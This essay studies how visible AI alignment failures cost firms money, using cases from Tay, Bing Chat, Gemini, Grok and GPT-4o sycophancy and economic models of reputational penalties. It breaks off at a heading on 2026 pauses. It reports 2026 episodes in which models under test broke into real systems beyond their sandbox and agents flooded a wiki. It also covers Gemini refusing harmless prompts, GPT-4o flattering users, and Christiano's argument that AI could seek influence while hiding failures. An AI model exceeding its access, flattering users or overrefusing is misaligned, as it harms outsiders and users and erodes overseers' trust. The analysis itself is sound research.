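# What visible alignment failures cost AI firms

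## Visible alignment failures and the ways they can cost a firm money

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter. Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman and learned from the people who wrote to it, and some of them soon got it to post racist and sexist messages. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu et al., 2025), a collection of chatbot failures, records an exchange in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay answered that it was "made up", adding a clapping emoji. Microsoft pulled the account after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. On March 25, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Five days later, Microsoft accidentally switched Tay back on during a test. The bot posted about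 smoking cannabis in front of the police, then repeated one sentence several times a second until the company took it offline again.

Chatbots have since become a large industry, and several of its leading firms have had an episode like Tay's. How much care firms take will depend partly on how much such episodes cost them, and on whether careless firms lose more money than careful ones.

The word "unintended" in Lee's apology points to alignment, here meaning the match between how an AI system behaves and how its developer means it to behave. The match isn't automatic, because nobody writes out a modern chatbot's behavior line by line. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual stages. A model first learns from a large amount of text, and its developers then train it on examples of good answers. Next, the model writes its own answers, a set of signals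 scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals may reward correctness, helpfulness, safety or simply what users like, and how the model ends up behaving depends on the weight each one gets. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, along with whatever the user types. A small change at any of these points can shift behavior in ways the developer did not foresee.

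Some people use "alignment" to mean a match with human values in general. The narrower sense, a match with the developer's wishes, suits a question about firms better, but a system can be perfectly aligned in this sense and still be nasty. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor, told Czopek (2025) in an interview for *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that all models are aligned to some set of ideals or preferences.

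A visible alignment failure is a public episode in which an AI system behaves in a way its developer did not intend or would not defend. Developers often admit that the behavior was unintended. For example, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* recounts that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, angrily ended conversations and claimed to be sentient in February 2023. Microsoft then conceded in *The new Bing & Edge* that long chats could produce "a style we didn't intend".

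The second half, "would not defend", covers cases where somebody at the firm intended the behavior. In February 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it to show its reasoning and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok had followed the instruction, so there was no technical fault, but the firm disowned the result. According to Czopek, an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had pushed the change on his own initiative, and said the instruction was not in line with the company's values.

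### Errors, misuse and permitted behavior

Some AI embarrassments are failures of competence rather than alignment. In a 2023 promotional video, Google's chatbot Bard answered a question, as Google wanted, but got a fact wrong. Investors may react to such a mistake because it suggests a weak product, whatever they think of the developer's care. The distinction also matters when reading statistics. Misinformation and fabrication make up more than a third of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, so a good part of any total from their collection concerns wrong answers.

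Deliberate misuse is a separate category, in which a person asks for something harmful and the system complies. Tay is a borderline case. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group, and many of the worst tweets came from a feature that let users make the bot repeat their words. The Holocaust answer did not come from that feature. Even the repeated tweets seem fair to count as alignment failures, since anyone who puts such a bot on a public network should expect people to test what it will repeat. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 15% of the incidents in their collection to intentional abuse, 76% to flaws in the model itself, and the rest to technical faults. Tay suggests that sorting incidents this way requires some judgment calls.

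Some visible failures involve behavior that the firm chose to allow. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that Grok's "Spicy Mode" for sexual content let users produce explicit pictures with prompts as simple as "remove her clothes". Making adult pictures is not an alignment failure in a product designed to make them, but around New Year 2026 users turned the tool on photographs of real women and children, and Grok published the results on X, Musk's social network. The case counts here under "would not defend" because X then professed "zero tolerance" for such output, though it could reasonably be called a product decision, since the firm had deliberately opened up the feature that users misused.

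A firm's own statements can't reliably settle such cases, because any company caught in a scandal has reason to call the behavior unintended. The best evidence is a standard the developer wrote down beforehand, as OpenAI did in one case. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and urged impulsive actions. The Model Spec, which OpenAI had already published to describe how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company's early diagnosis was that several changes had combined badly. One was a new scoring signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favored agreeable answers and helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

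Two further cases show why a failure is a poor guide to how strict a developer has been. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, attributed this partly to the company's precautions in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not always return one ethnicity, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense, such as those for particular historical settings. The model also became far more cautious than Google wanted and refused harmless prompts.

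Grok went wrong in the opposite direction. In early July 2025 xAI revised the system prompt, telling the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. The Grok account later posted a technical explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) copied to his blog. It described ablations, meaning trials that remove one part at a time to see what changes, and these had traced the trouble to three lines of instructions. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another had it reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third had it reply like a human and stay engaging. Together they led Grok to go along with whatever hatred was already in the thread. (The line about politically incorrect claims, which drew most of the press attention, is not among the three.)

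An over-corrected model and a loosely restricted one both produced visible alignment failures, and both makers called the result unintended. A developer should count as less cautious only if evidence other than the failure itself shows that it tests less, restricts less or releases sooner than its rivals. It would be circular to call a developer careless because its product failed and then ask whether careless developers have failures that cost more.

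### The main episodes

The episodes described so far involved words and pictures. In 2026 the public began to hear about AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, breaking into other people's systems. In July OpenAI announced that models under evaluation had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, then searched more than 141,000 of its own security test runs. It found that three of its models had broken into three organizations' systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

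The Claude cases are hard to classify. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, believing the repository was part of the exercise. Another, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 real ones and compromised a company's application, but stopped once it recognized that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. TechSpot reported that Anthropic blamed a "failure of operational security" and also granted that its models are not "perfectly aligned". These explanations can both be true, since the set-up mistake gave the models internet access and a better-aligned model would have been slower to use it in these ways.

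These cases also show that a failure can go unnoticed until the company or an outsider reports it. The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing before the company contacted them. OpenAI, by contrast, had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. It acknowledged this in September, a day after independent researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month, the company disclosed six more incidents and a framework for reporting what it called misalignment. The framework covers models that act without authorization, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. OpenAI soon made a further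 disclosure, reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026).

The table lists the main episodes by the date they became public. For Grok's images, it uses the lower of two estimates in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). It omits Bard's error for the reason given above.

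| Public since | Developer and system | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Microsoft, Tay | Chatbot posts offensive messages on Twitter | Vanian |
| February 2023 | Microsoft, Bing Chat | Search chatbot turns hostile and claims to be sentient | TechRadar |
| February 2024 | Google, Gemini | Image generator draws people inaccurately and refuses harmless requests | Raghavan |
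| February 2025 | xAI, Grok | Chatbot follows an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Czopek |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Updated model flatters users and encourages impulsive acts | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | xAI, Grok | Chatbot brings up "white genocide" in answers about baseball and taxes | Czopek |
| July 2025 | xAI, Grok | Chatbot posts antisemitic comments and praises Hitler | Czopek |
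| January 2026 | xAI, Grok | Chatbot posts at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days | Conger and colleagues |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, models under test | Models hack into Hugging Face | Fatimah |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude models under test | Models break into the systems of three organizations | Axios |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, agents | Agents fill a dormant German wiki with posts | SiliconANGLE |
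| September 2026 | OpenAI, several models | Models engage with US government websites | Associated Press |

### How a failure turns into a cost

A direct cost is money that a firm pays because of a failure: fines, settlements, legal fees, repair work. A reputational penalty is the fall in the firm's value beyond its direct costs, which happens because customers, investors or partners now expect less of it. Value here means market value, the share price times the number of shares, or for a private firm the value implied by its latest funding round. As a sum:

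reputational penalty = fall in market value caused by the failure − direct costs

Suppose a firm loses $10 billion of market value on the news of a failure. If investors expect $3 billion of fines, legal bills and repairs, the reputational penalty is the remaining $7 billion. This subtraction is a bit crude. If the firm switches off a popular feature, the lost subscriptions count towards the $7 billion because they are not money paid out, even if nobody thinks worse of the firm's character.

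Le Jeune and colleagues sort the harm to companies that deploy chatbots into reputation damage, legal liability and financial loss, and classify each incident by its most serious consequence. Almost 90% of the incidents are classed as reputation damage and only two as financial loss. But negative coverage in major international media is enough for their highest severity grade, and their collection contains only publicly reported failures, a bias they acknowledge. Their figure shows that failures attract bad press, but not whether bad press costs the firm money, which is harder to establish.

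A visible alignment failure can cost a firm money in five main ways. The firm may have to restrict, withdraw or delay the product, which takes up engineers' time and leaves the firm with less to sell. Investors may sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in stock. Business customers and government agencies that build the firm's model into their own services risk being drawn into its scandals, so they may cancel a contract or give the next one to a rival. Ordinary users may leave, though they may also stay, and curiosity may even attract new ones. Courts and regulators may impose fines, award damages or ban the product in a country.

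These routes overlap. Investors sell because they foresee lost contracts, departing users and fines, so adding a fall in market value to those later losses would count the same losses twice. A failure also need not lead to any of them. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit response in 6,893 of them. An existing classification of safety measures, derived from published frameworks, did not cover all the responses, so they added categories for restrictions on products, legal and regulatory action, and financial and market controls. These three correspond fairly well to the routes above. They also added a category for avoidance and denial.

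### Why the cost matters for competition

Caution costs an AI developer money because testing takes time, restrictions irritate users, and a late release gives rivals a chance to sign up customers first. Before OpenAI launched its sycophantic update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a product its customers apparently wanted because a few testers were uneasy. It released the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

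If visible alignment failures drive away customers and contracts, a firm has a selfish reason to listen to its testers, and a careful developer with a lead can expect to keep it while hastier rivals lose business. If such failures cost firms little, the careful developer spends money on tests and delays its releases for little return. Sooner or later, a competitor that skipped those precautions overtakes it, or it starts skipping them too.

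To give firms a reason to be cautious, failures must also cost careless firms more than careful ones. If one chatbot's scandal makes customers wary of all chatbots, careful developers lose business too. Firms can also be punished for looking for failures. Anthropic found the break-ins it announced in July 2026 by searching 141,000 test runs, and a developer that never looked would have had a cleaner public record.

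## When the threat to reputation makes caution pay

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when fear for its reputation keeps a seller honest. They imagined a market where no court enforces a promise of good quality, and showed that a seller there keeps its promise only if the profit it expects from future sales is worth more than the extra money it could make by cheating once.

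In their model, buyers can't tell before they pay whether a product is any better than some minimum. A seller can therefore make the cheap version, charge the price of the good one and keep the difference. Buyers talk to each other, so by the next round they all know and none of them comes back. Losing customers isn't enough to keep sellers honest, because ordinary competition pushes prices down to the cost of production, and a firm that earns nothing above its costs loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers who see this expect to be cheated, so they refuse to pay for high quality. The solution is a price far enough above cost that an honest firm earns a steady profit, which it would lose by cheating.

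In an example with invented figures, a seller earns $10 million a year above its costs. At a discount rate of 10%, meaning $1.10 next year is worth $1 now, an endless stream of such profits is worth $10 million ÷ 0.10, or $100 million, today. If cheating would bring in $60 million once but end those profits, the seller earns more by staying honest. If competition cuts the yearly profit to $4 million, the stream is worth only $40 million, so the seller cheats. Price competition, which customers usually welcome, can therefore remove a firm's financial reason to treat them well.

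Firms also spend money on advertising, logos and expensive shopfronts, which acts something like collateral because they can't get it back if customers leave. A firm with many products may have more at stake, because buyers who feel cheated by one product may avoid the others too. By this logic, a bad chatbot could cost Google or Microsoft sales elsewhere in the business, but only if customers hold the whole company responsible.

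### A condition for AI developers

Two changes fit this reasoning to AI. A developer rarely chooses a failure outright. It skips a test or loosens a restriction, and a failure becomes more likely. And when one happens, only some of the customers leave, whereas Klein and Leffler's buyers all go at once. A developer that cares only about money should then pay for caution if

reduction in the yearly chance of a visible failure × (share of customers lost × yearly profit ÷ discount rate + direct cost) > yearly cost of caution

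The part in brackets is the cost of one failure, which combines the direct cost with the share of future profits the firm loses when customers leave. As in the seller's case above, the present value of all future profits is yearly profit divided by the discount rate. The right-hand side covers testing and any sales the firm gives up by restricting or delaying its product.

This example again uses invented numbers. A developer earns $2 billion a year in profit and uses a discount rate of 10%, so its future profits are worth $20 billion. Caution costs $0.3 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a failure from 30% to 10%. A failure has a direct cost of $0.5 billion. If it also drives away 2% of customers, the firm loses $0.4 billion in future profits, for a total of $0.9 billion. Caution then saves an average of 0.2 × $0.9 billion = $0.18 billion a year, which is less than it costs. If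 10% of customers leave instead, a failure costs $2.5 billion and caution saves an average of $0.5 billion a year, so it pays for itself.

The break-even point is 5%. The table shows how the result moves when other assumptions change.

| Customers who leave | Change to the example | Expected yearly saving | Does caution pay at $0.3 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | $0.18 billion | No |
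| 5% | None | $0.30 billion | Breaks even |
| 10% | None | $0.50 billion | Yes |
| 10% | They come back after a year | $0.14 billion | No |
| 10% | Discount rate of 25% | $0.26 billion | No |
| 10% | Profit grows 5% a year | $0.90 billion | Yes |

Most of the loss comes from customers who never return. If they come back after a year, the firm loses little more than one year's profit on them, so firms have less reason to be careful when the public forgets quickly. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that, in their model, it takes a higher price to keep a seller honest when buyers forget the cheating or new buyers arrive who never heard about it. A high discount rate has much the same effect as forgetting. For example, a start-up that may not exist in three years has little reason to protect its sales ten years from now.

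Expected growth has the opposite effect, because a firm that expects to be much bigger later has more to lose now. Investors in AI pay for profits they expect many years ahead, so even a developer that loses money today can have good reason to fear for its reputation.

### Who gets hurt

The share of customers who leave probably depends a good deal on whom the failure harmed. The best evidence comes from older industries, where economists have compared the penalties for fraud with those for pollution.

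Researchers usually measure the reputational penalty with an event study, which estimates the effect of news on a firm's value from abnormal returns around the date of the news. An abnormal return is a share's return minus the return expected from the market's movement. If a share normally moves in step with the market and drops 3% on a day when the market drops 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. Researchers convert the abnormal return into dollars and subtract the direct costs to get the reputational penalty.

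Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott published the classic study of corporate fraud in 1993. According to a University of Washington news release, they collected 132 cases of alleged and actual fraud from 1978 to 1987. After the first press reports of fraud against private parties, the accused company lost $60.8 million of market value on average. Fines, restitution and other legal costs explained only 5.5% of that, or about $3.3 million. The two economists attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. Karpoff concluded that the market disciplines firms better than new regulation would, and he still held that view after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

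Such a remainder can include more than reputational loss. When a company has inflated its accounts, for example, part of the fall in its share price corrects the earlier exaggeration. In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin attributed 8.8% of the loss to expected legal penalties and 66.6% to reputation, which leaves about a quarter for the correction. Even after this adjustment, the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

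The results for pollution are very different. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that the share prices of companies accused of breaking environmental laws fell, but by amounts similar to the legal penalties. The asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper gives the details. The sample had 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and first reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average. In the 148 cases with penalty data, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the firm's market value, and shareholders lost only 0.62%.

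One likely reason shareholders lost less than the firm had to pay is that newspapers first reported some cases at settlement, when investors had already heard about them. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) supports this, finding that share prices barely moved when the first report was of a settlement. Among the 35 other cases with known penalties, the average legal penalty was 1.70% of market value and the average share loss was 1.55%, leaving no loss to attribute to reputation. Excluding settlement cases from the 2005 study in the same way leaves about 20.5% of the loss attributable to reputation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

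Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced this result with the original cases, then repeated the study on newer ones and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the firms that paid them.

A company pays much more for defrauding its customers than for poisoning a river because it needs those customers' future business. Lott and colleagues give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream suffer, but they never bought anything from the company, so they can't punish it by buying less. Its customers still get metal parts with a good coating. The fishermen suffer third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are not the firm's customers, investors or partners.

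Fraud and pollution differ in other ways too, and according to the 1999 paper, the violations in its sample may simply have done little damage. A better test would compare similar offenses, under similar regulators, that harmed different victims. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) came close to such a test with 40 British cases from 2001 to 2011. The regulators of the time normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the fine, so investors learned of the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day. The 40 cases were those left from 341 announcements after the removal of individuals, unlisted firms and cases where the news had leaked or something else could have moved the share price.

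In the 26 cases where a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable financial products, its shares fell by an abnormal 2.62% over three days. In the 14 cases where the victims were outsiders, as with lax controls on money laundering, the shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. Across the whole sample, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines. The second group is small, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant, and the pattern held when most of the excluded cases were added back.

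Breaking the rules can be more profitable than following them when a firm faces no reputational penalty. *Profiting from Pollution*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, finds that environmental violations in the United States are profitable in aggregate even after penalties. One of its examples is the mining company ASARCO, which settled with the government in 2015 over violations at a copper smelter since 2005. The company agreed to spend an estimated $150 million to comply, plus a $4.5 million penalty and $9 million on extra projects. If the whole $150 million had been due in 2005 and the company could earn 5% a year on it, the ten-year delay would have been worth about $94 million, roughly seven times the penalty and the extra projects combined.

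AI failures can harm a developer's own customers or outsiders. OpenAI's sycophantic update misled the company's users, so it looks like an ordinary defective product. When Grok undressed women in photographs, or OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the failures mainly harmed outsiders, as pollution does. If AI customers behave like the electroplater's, failures that mainly harm outsiders should cost developers little beyond fines and legal bills.

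There is reason to doubt that they will, though. Dumping chemicals doesn't make the plating worse, so customers learn nothing about the product from it. But a model that breaks into a stranger's computers may be the same one a customer is about to let into its own, and the customer could reasonably avoid the developer purely out of self-interest. Harm to outsiders should therefore cost an AI developer more than it costs a polluter, at least when the same thing could plausibly happen to a customer. A bank that uses a model to summarize contracts, for example, learns much less about its own risk from a scandal over altered photographs.

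### Customers with nowhere to go, and firms in a race

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers lose nothing by leaving a seller who cheats, because another seller offers the same product at the same price. In AI, the other products may be worse. A software company that finds one model much better at programming than the rest will tolerate a lot of embarrassing behavior from it, and so will a firm that has spent a year building its systems around that model. In the example above, a strong lead over rivals might cut the share of customers who leave from 10% to 2%, and caution would no longer pay.

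This can reinforce itself, because if a developer gets ahead partly by skipping tests, its lead then shields it from the consequences. A careful developer with a lead has the same protection but needs it less.

The condition also leaves out prizes that a firm doesn't yet have. Suppose that caution slows the developer down and lowers its chance of winning a future market worth $100 billion by 2 percentage points a year. That adds $2 billion to the yearly cost of caution, far more than the $0.5 billion that caution saves even in the favorable case. A failure might also lower the firm's chance of winning by scaring off partners and investors it needs. But for caution to pay with these numbers, a single failure would have to cut that chance by more than 9 percentage points.

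The threat to reputation weakens when a firm believes the race will soon end. In a footnote, Klein and Leffler consider what happens if everyone knows the last period in which a firm will sell anything. The firm will certainly cheat in that period, since it has no later sales to lose. Buyers know this and won't pay for quality then, so the firm has no reason to be honest in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If the end date is uncertain, the firm can still have a reason to stay honest. A developer that thinks some breakthrough will soon settle the competition for good is in a similar position, and it won't worry much about losing customers five years from now.

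### When rivals share the blame

A failure can also cost other firms money, an effect called a spillover. Klein and Leffler mention the extreme case, in which buyers can't tell which firm made the product. Poor quality from one seller then costs every seller some future business, and the seller responsible bears only part of the loss. Most people know which chatbot they are talking to, but one scandal may still convince them that chatbots in general are unreliable. They may also not know which developer's model their bank's help page uses.

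Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example. A failure at one of them still drives away customers equal to 10% of one firm's base, but the loss is spread evenly, so each firm loses 2%. The firm that failed now loses $0.9 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Caution saves that firm $0.18 billion a year, less than the $0.3 billion it costs, and saves each of the four rivals $0.08 billion. If all five are careful, each gains $0.18 billion from its own caution and $0.32 billion from the others', or $0.5 billion in total. That is more than the $0.3 billion cost, so every firm would be better off if all five were careful, but each firm still does better by not paying for caution itself.

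*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this kind of collective action problem as a general danger in AI, because competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety even when all would gain from investing more. The paper argues that cooperation is easier when companies trust each other to cooperate (high trust), gain a lot if everyone does (shared upside) and lose a lot if nobody does (shared downside). It is also easier when a company loses little by being careful alone (low exposure) and gains little by being careless while the others take care (low advantage).

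In the example, exposure and advantage are each $0.12 billion a year. A firm that takes care alone spends $0.3 billion to save $0.18 billion. If one firm stops taking care while the other four continue, it loses that $0.18 billion saving but avoids spending the $0.3 billion.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* recommends correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies can safely ignore safety risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. That would help where firms misjudge the stakes. The five firms here are not mistaken, so better information would leave each with the same reason to free-ride. Removing that reason requires changing their payoffs. If fines and damages raised the direct cost of a failure from $0.5 billion to more than $1.1 billion, each firm would find caution worthwhile whatever the others did. The paper also suggests outside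 oversight and incentives to meet high safety standards, which would change the payoffs directly.

A scandal at one firm can also help its rivals, if unhappy customers switch to them. This rewards caution only if those customers choose their next supplier for its record. If they simply take the next-best chatbot, a careless rival gains as much as a careful one.

### Failures nobody sees

The condition includes only visible failures. A precaution that prevents only hidden failures saves the developer nothing, however much harm it prevents. A firm can also make failures less visible without making them less common, for instance by filtering out the outputs that journalists are likely to test. If that's cheaper than finding the cause, the firm has a financial incentive to do it.

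Suppose a firm can spend $0.3 billion a year on either a filter or research into why its model misbehaves. The filter cuts the yearly chance of a scandal by 0.2 and changes nothing else. The research cuts that chance by only 0.1 but also prevents many failures that nobody would have noticed. With 10% of customers at stake, the filter saves an expected $0.5 billion a year and the research $0.25 billion. A firm that only wants to maximize profit would buy the filter, because the research saves less than it costs.

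The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He wrote that training is good at producing whatever people can measure, which is often a stand-in for what they want, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. People notice the gap and patch it for a while, but patching becomes too hard as systems grow more complex. Christiano also described AI systems that seek influence and behave well because good behavior is the best way to get it. Society might not respond to such systems without a clear warning, and if developers are good at stamping out small failures, it may never get a medium-sized one. In a market that relies on scandals to discipline firms, the penalties could therefore work as intended on every failure customers see and still leave the dangerous ones in place.

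The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that people already delegate work to agents who know more than they do, such as lawyers and managers. He saw nothing in economists' extensive research on these relationships to suggest that cleverer agents bring disaster. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in 2020 and thought it did little to settle the question, partly because its models rarely include agents far more capable than the people they serve and usually assume that someone can enforce the contract. Klein and Leffler dropped the second assumption, but reputation can replace the courts only if customers eventually find out what they bought.

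Fixing visible failures can also reduce hidden ones, because the two often have the same cause. If a company repairs a training signal that made its chatbot flatter people, the flattery should decline in private conversations as well as in the ones that users post online. How much this helps depends on the kind of repair. Filters do nothing for hidden failures, while changes to training may reduce them a lot, or may only teach the model to behave well when someone is likely to be watching.

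Hidden failures can still become public, as the posts on the German wiki and the Claude break-ins eventually did. The more failures become public, the more closely the market's penalties match the harm done. A rule requiring every developer to disclose the failures it finds would remove some of the advantage of keeping quiet, but each developer would still have a reason not to look very hard.

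## Limits, rollbacks and delayed products

After a visible failure, a firm's first loss usually comes from its own decision to restrict or withdraw the product it has just released. Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4o are the easiest cases to follow because both companies publicly explained what they changed and why.

### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a preview on February 7 (Microsoft, 2023). More than a million people joined the waitlist within 48 hours, according to Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends. Within a week, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot was hostile to them. Fortune (2023) printed one on February 14 in which the chatbot gave the wrong date, rejected the user's correction and suggested that the user apologize. It also wrote, "Stop arguing with me, and let me help you with something else." A Microsoft spokesperson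 said that the company expected mistakes during a preview.

Some of the bot's followers called it Sydney, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat one month in* (2023). This was Microsoft's internal code name, and the bot sometimes used it for itself in long conversations. The most famous of those conversations was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. It lasted two hours, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*. The bot told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

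A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft said the trouble came in chats of 15 or more questions. It explained that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied users' tone, so it could become hostile if they were. Microsoft thought most people would never see this. In the same post, it welcomed people's use of the chat for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen, and thanked the testers who had kept a session going for two hours.

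Microsoft then made such sessions impossible by limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day from February 17, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn was one question and one reply, and after the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Willison also noticed aggressive filters that cut the bot off when people encouraged it to talk about its opinions or feelings.

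Microsoft defended the limits with its own data, writing that the vast majority of users found their answer within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A turn contains two messages, so the 1% figure covers only conversations of at least 25 turns, five times the new limit. Microsoft gave no figure for conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the limit also ruled out.

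Users complained, and Microsoft began to loosen the limits within days. In *The new Bing and Edge*, posted the following week, Microsoft raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and promised 100 per day soon. Willison saw the daily limit reach 100 about a week after the first limits. The session limit then rose to 10 turns and later to 15, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Around the end of May it rose from 20 to 30, with 300 turns a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Increased Limits, Added More Travel Visuals* (2023) and Microsoft's release notes.

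Microsoft had located the trouble at a length of 15, so when it raised the limit past that, it presumably believed that it had dealt with the behavior itself and no longer needed to keep people away from it. In September, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin wrote that "Nobody hits 30" and that the limit now served mostly to slow down bots, as Search Engine Roundtable reported.

Microsoft spent some of its repair work undoing earlier repairs. It announced a turn counter, a switch between precise, balanced and creative answers, and fixes for behaviors that "unnecessarily constrained responses" or made the bot seem defensive.

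Microsoft wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate chats, and that it had opened the preview to find them. That is a fair reason to run a preview, but Microsoft had at least one earlier warning. Willison reported that evidence of the misbehavior had been in a public support thread since November 23, 2022, after quiet trials in India and possibly elsewhere. That was 11 weeks before the launch.

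### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a quicker remedy in April 2025, when its GPT-4o update turned out to be sycophantic. It could do a rollback, which means withdrawing a model or update and restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said briefly that the update was supposed to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive, but that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, published on May 2, OpenAI described the training changes that had weakened its check on flattery. It said each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the flattery worse in some cases.

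Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, checked its safety and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. None of these steps measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than people who enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

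The A/B test probably made matters worse. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had pushed the model towards agreeable answers in training. The model had therefore already learned to do well on part of the test. OpenAI then overruled its uneasy expert testers, partly because of the good result.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in wide use for only a few days, but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote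 them.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, announce even subtle updates and consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice.

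| | Bing Chat, 2023 | GPT-4o, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first release to first restriction | 10 days | 3 days |
| Length of the restriction | Under a week at 5 turns, over 3 months below 30 turns | About 24 hours to restore the old version |
| What users lost | Long conversations, and talk about the bot's opinions and feelings | The update's improvements, along with its flattery |
| Lasting changes | Turn limits and a choice of tone | Behavior can block a launch, new tests for sycophancy |

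OpenAI suffered less largely because it could return to a finished older model, and most users probably hardly noticed the switch. Microsoft had no earlier Bing Chat, so it had to restrict the new one. A firm with a new product may have to withdraw it altogether. *Bing Unbound* recounts how Meta did this after three days with a scientific writing tool that made too many factual errors. A firm can also switch off the part that failed, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people.

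### Pauses and a canceled launch in 2026

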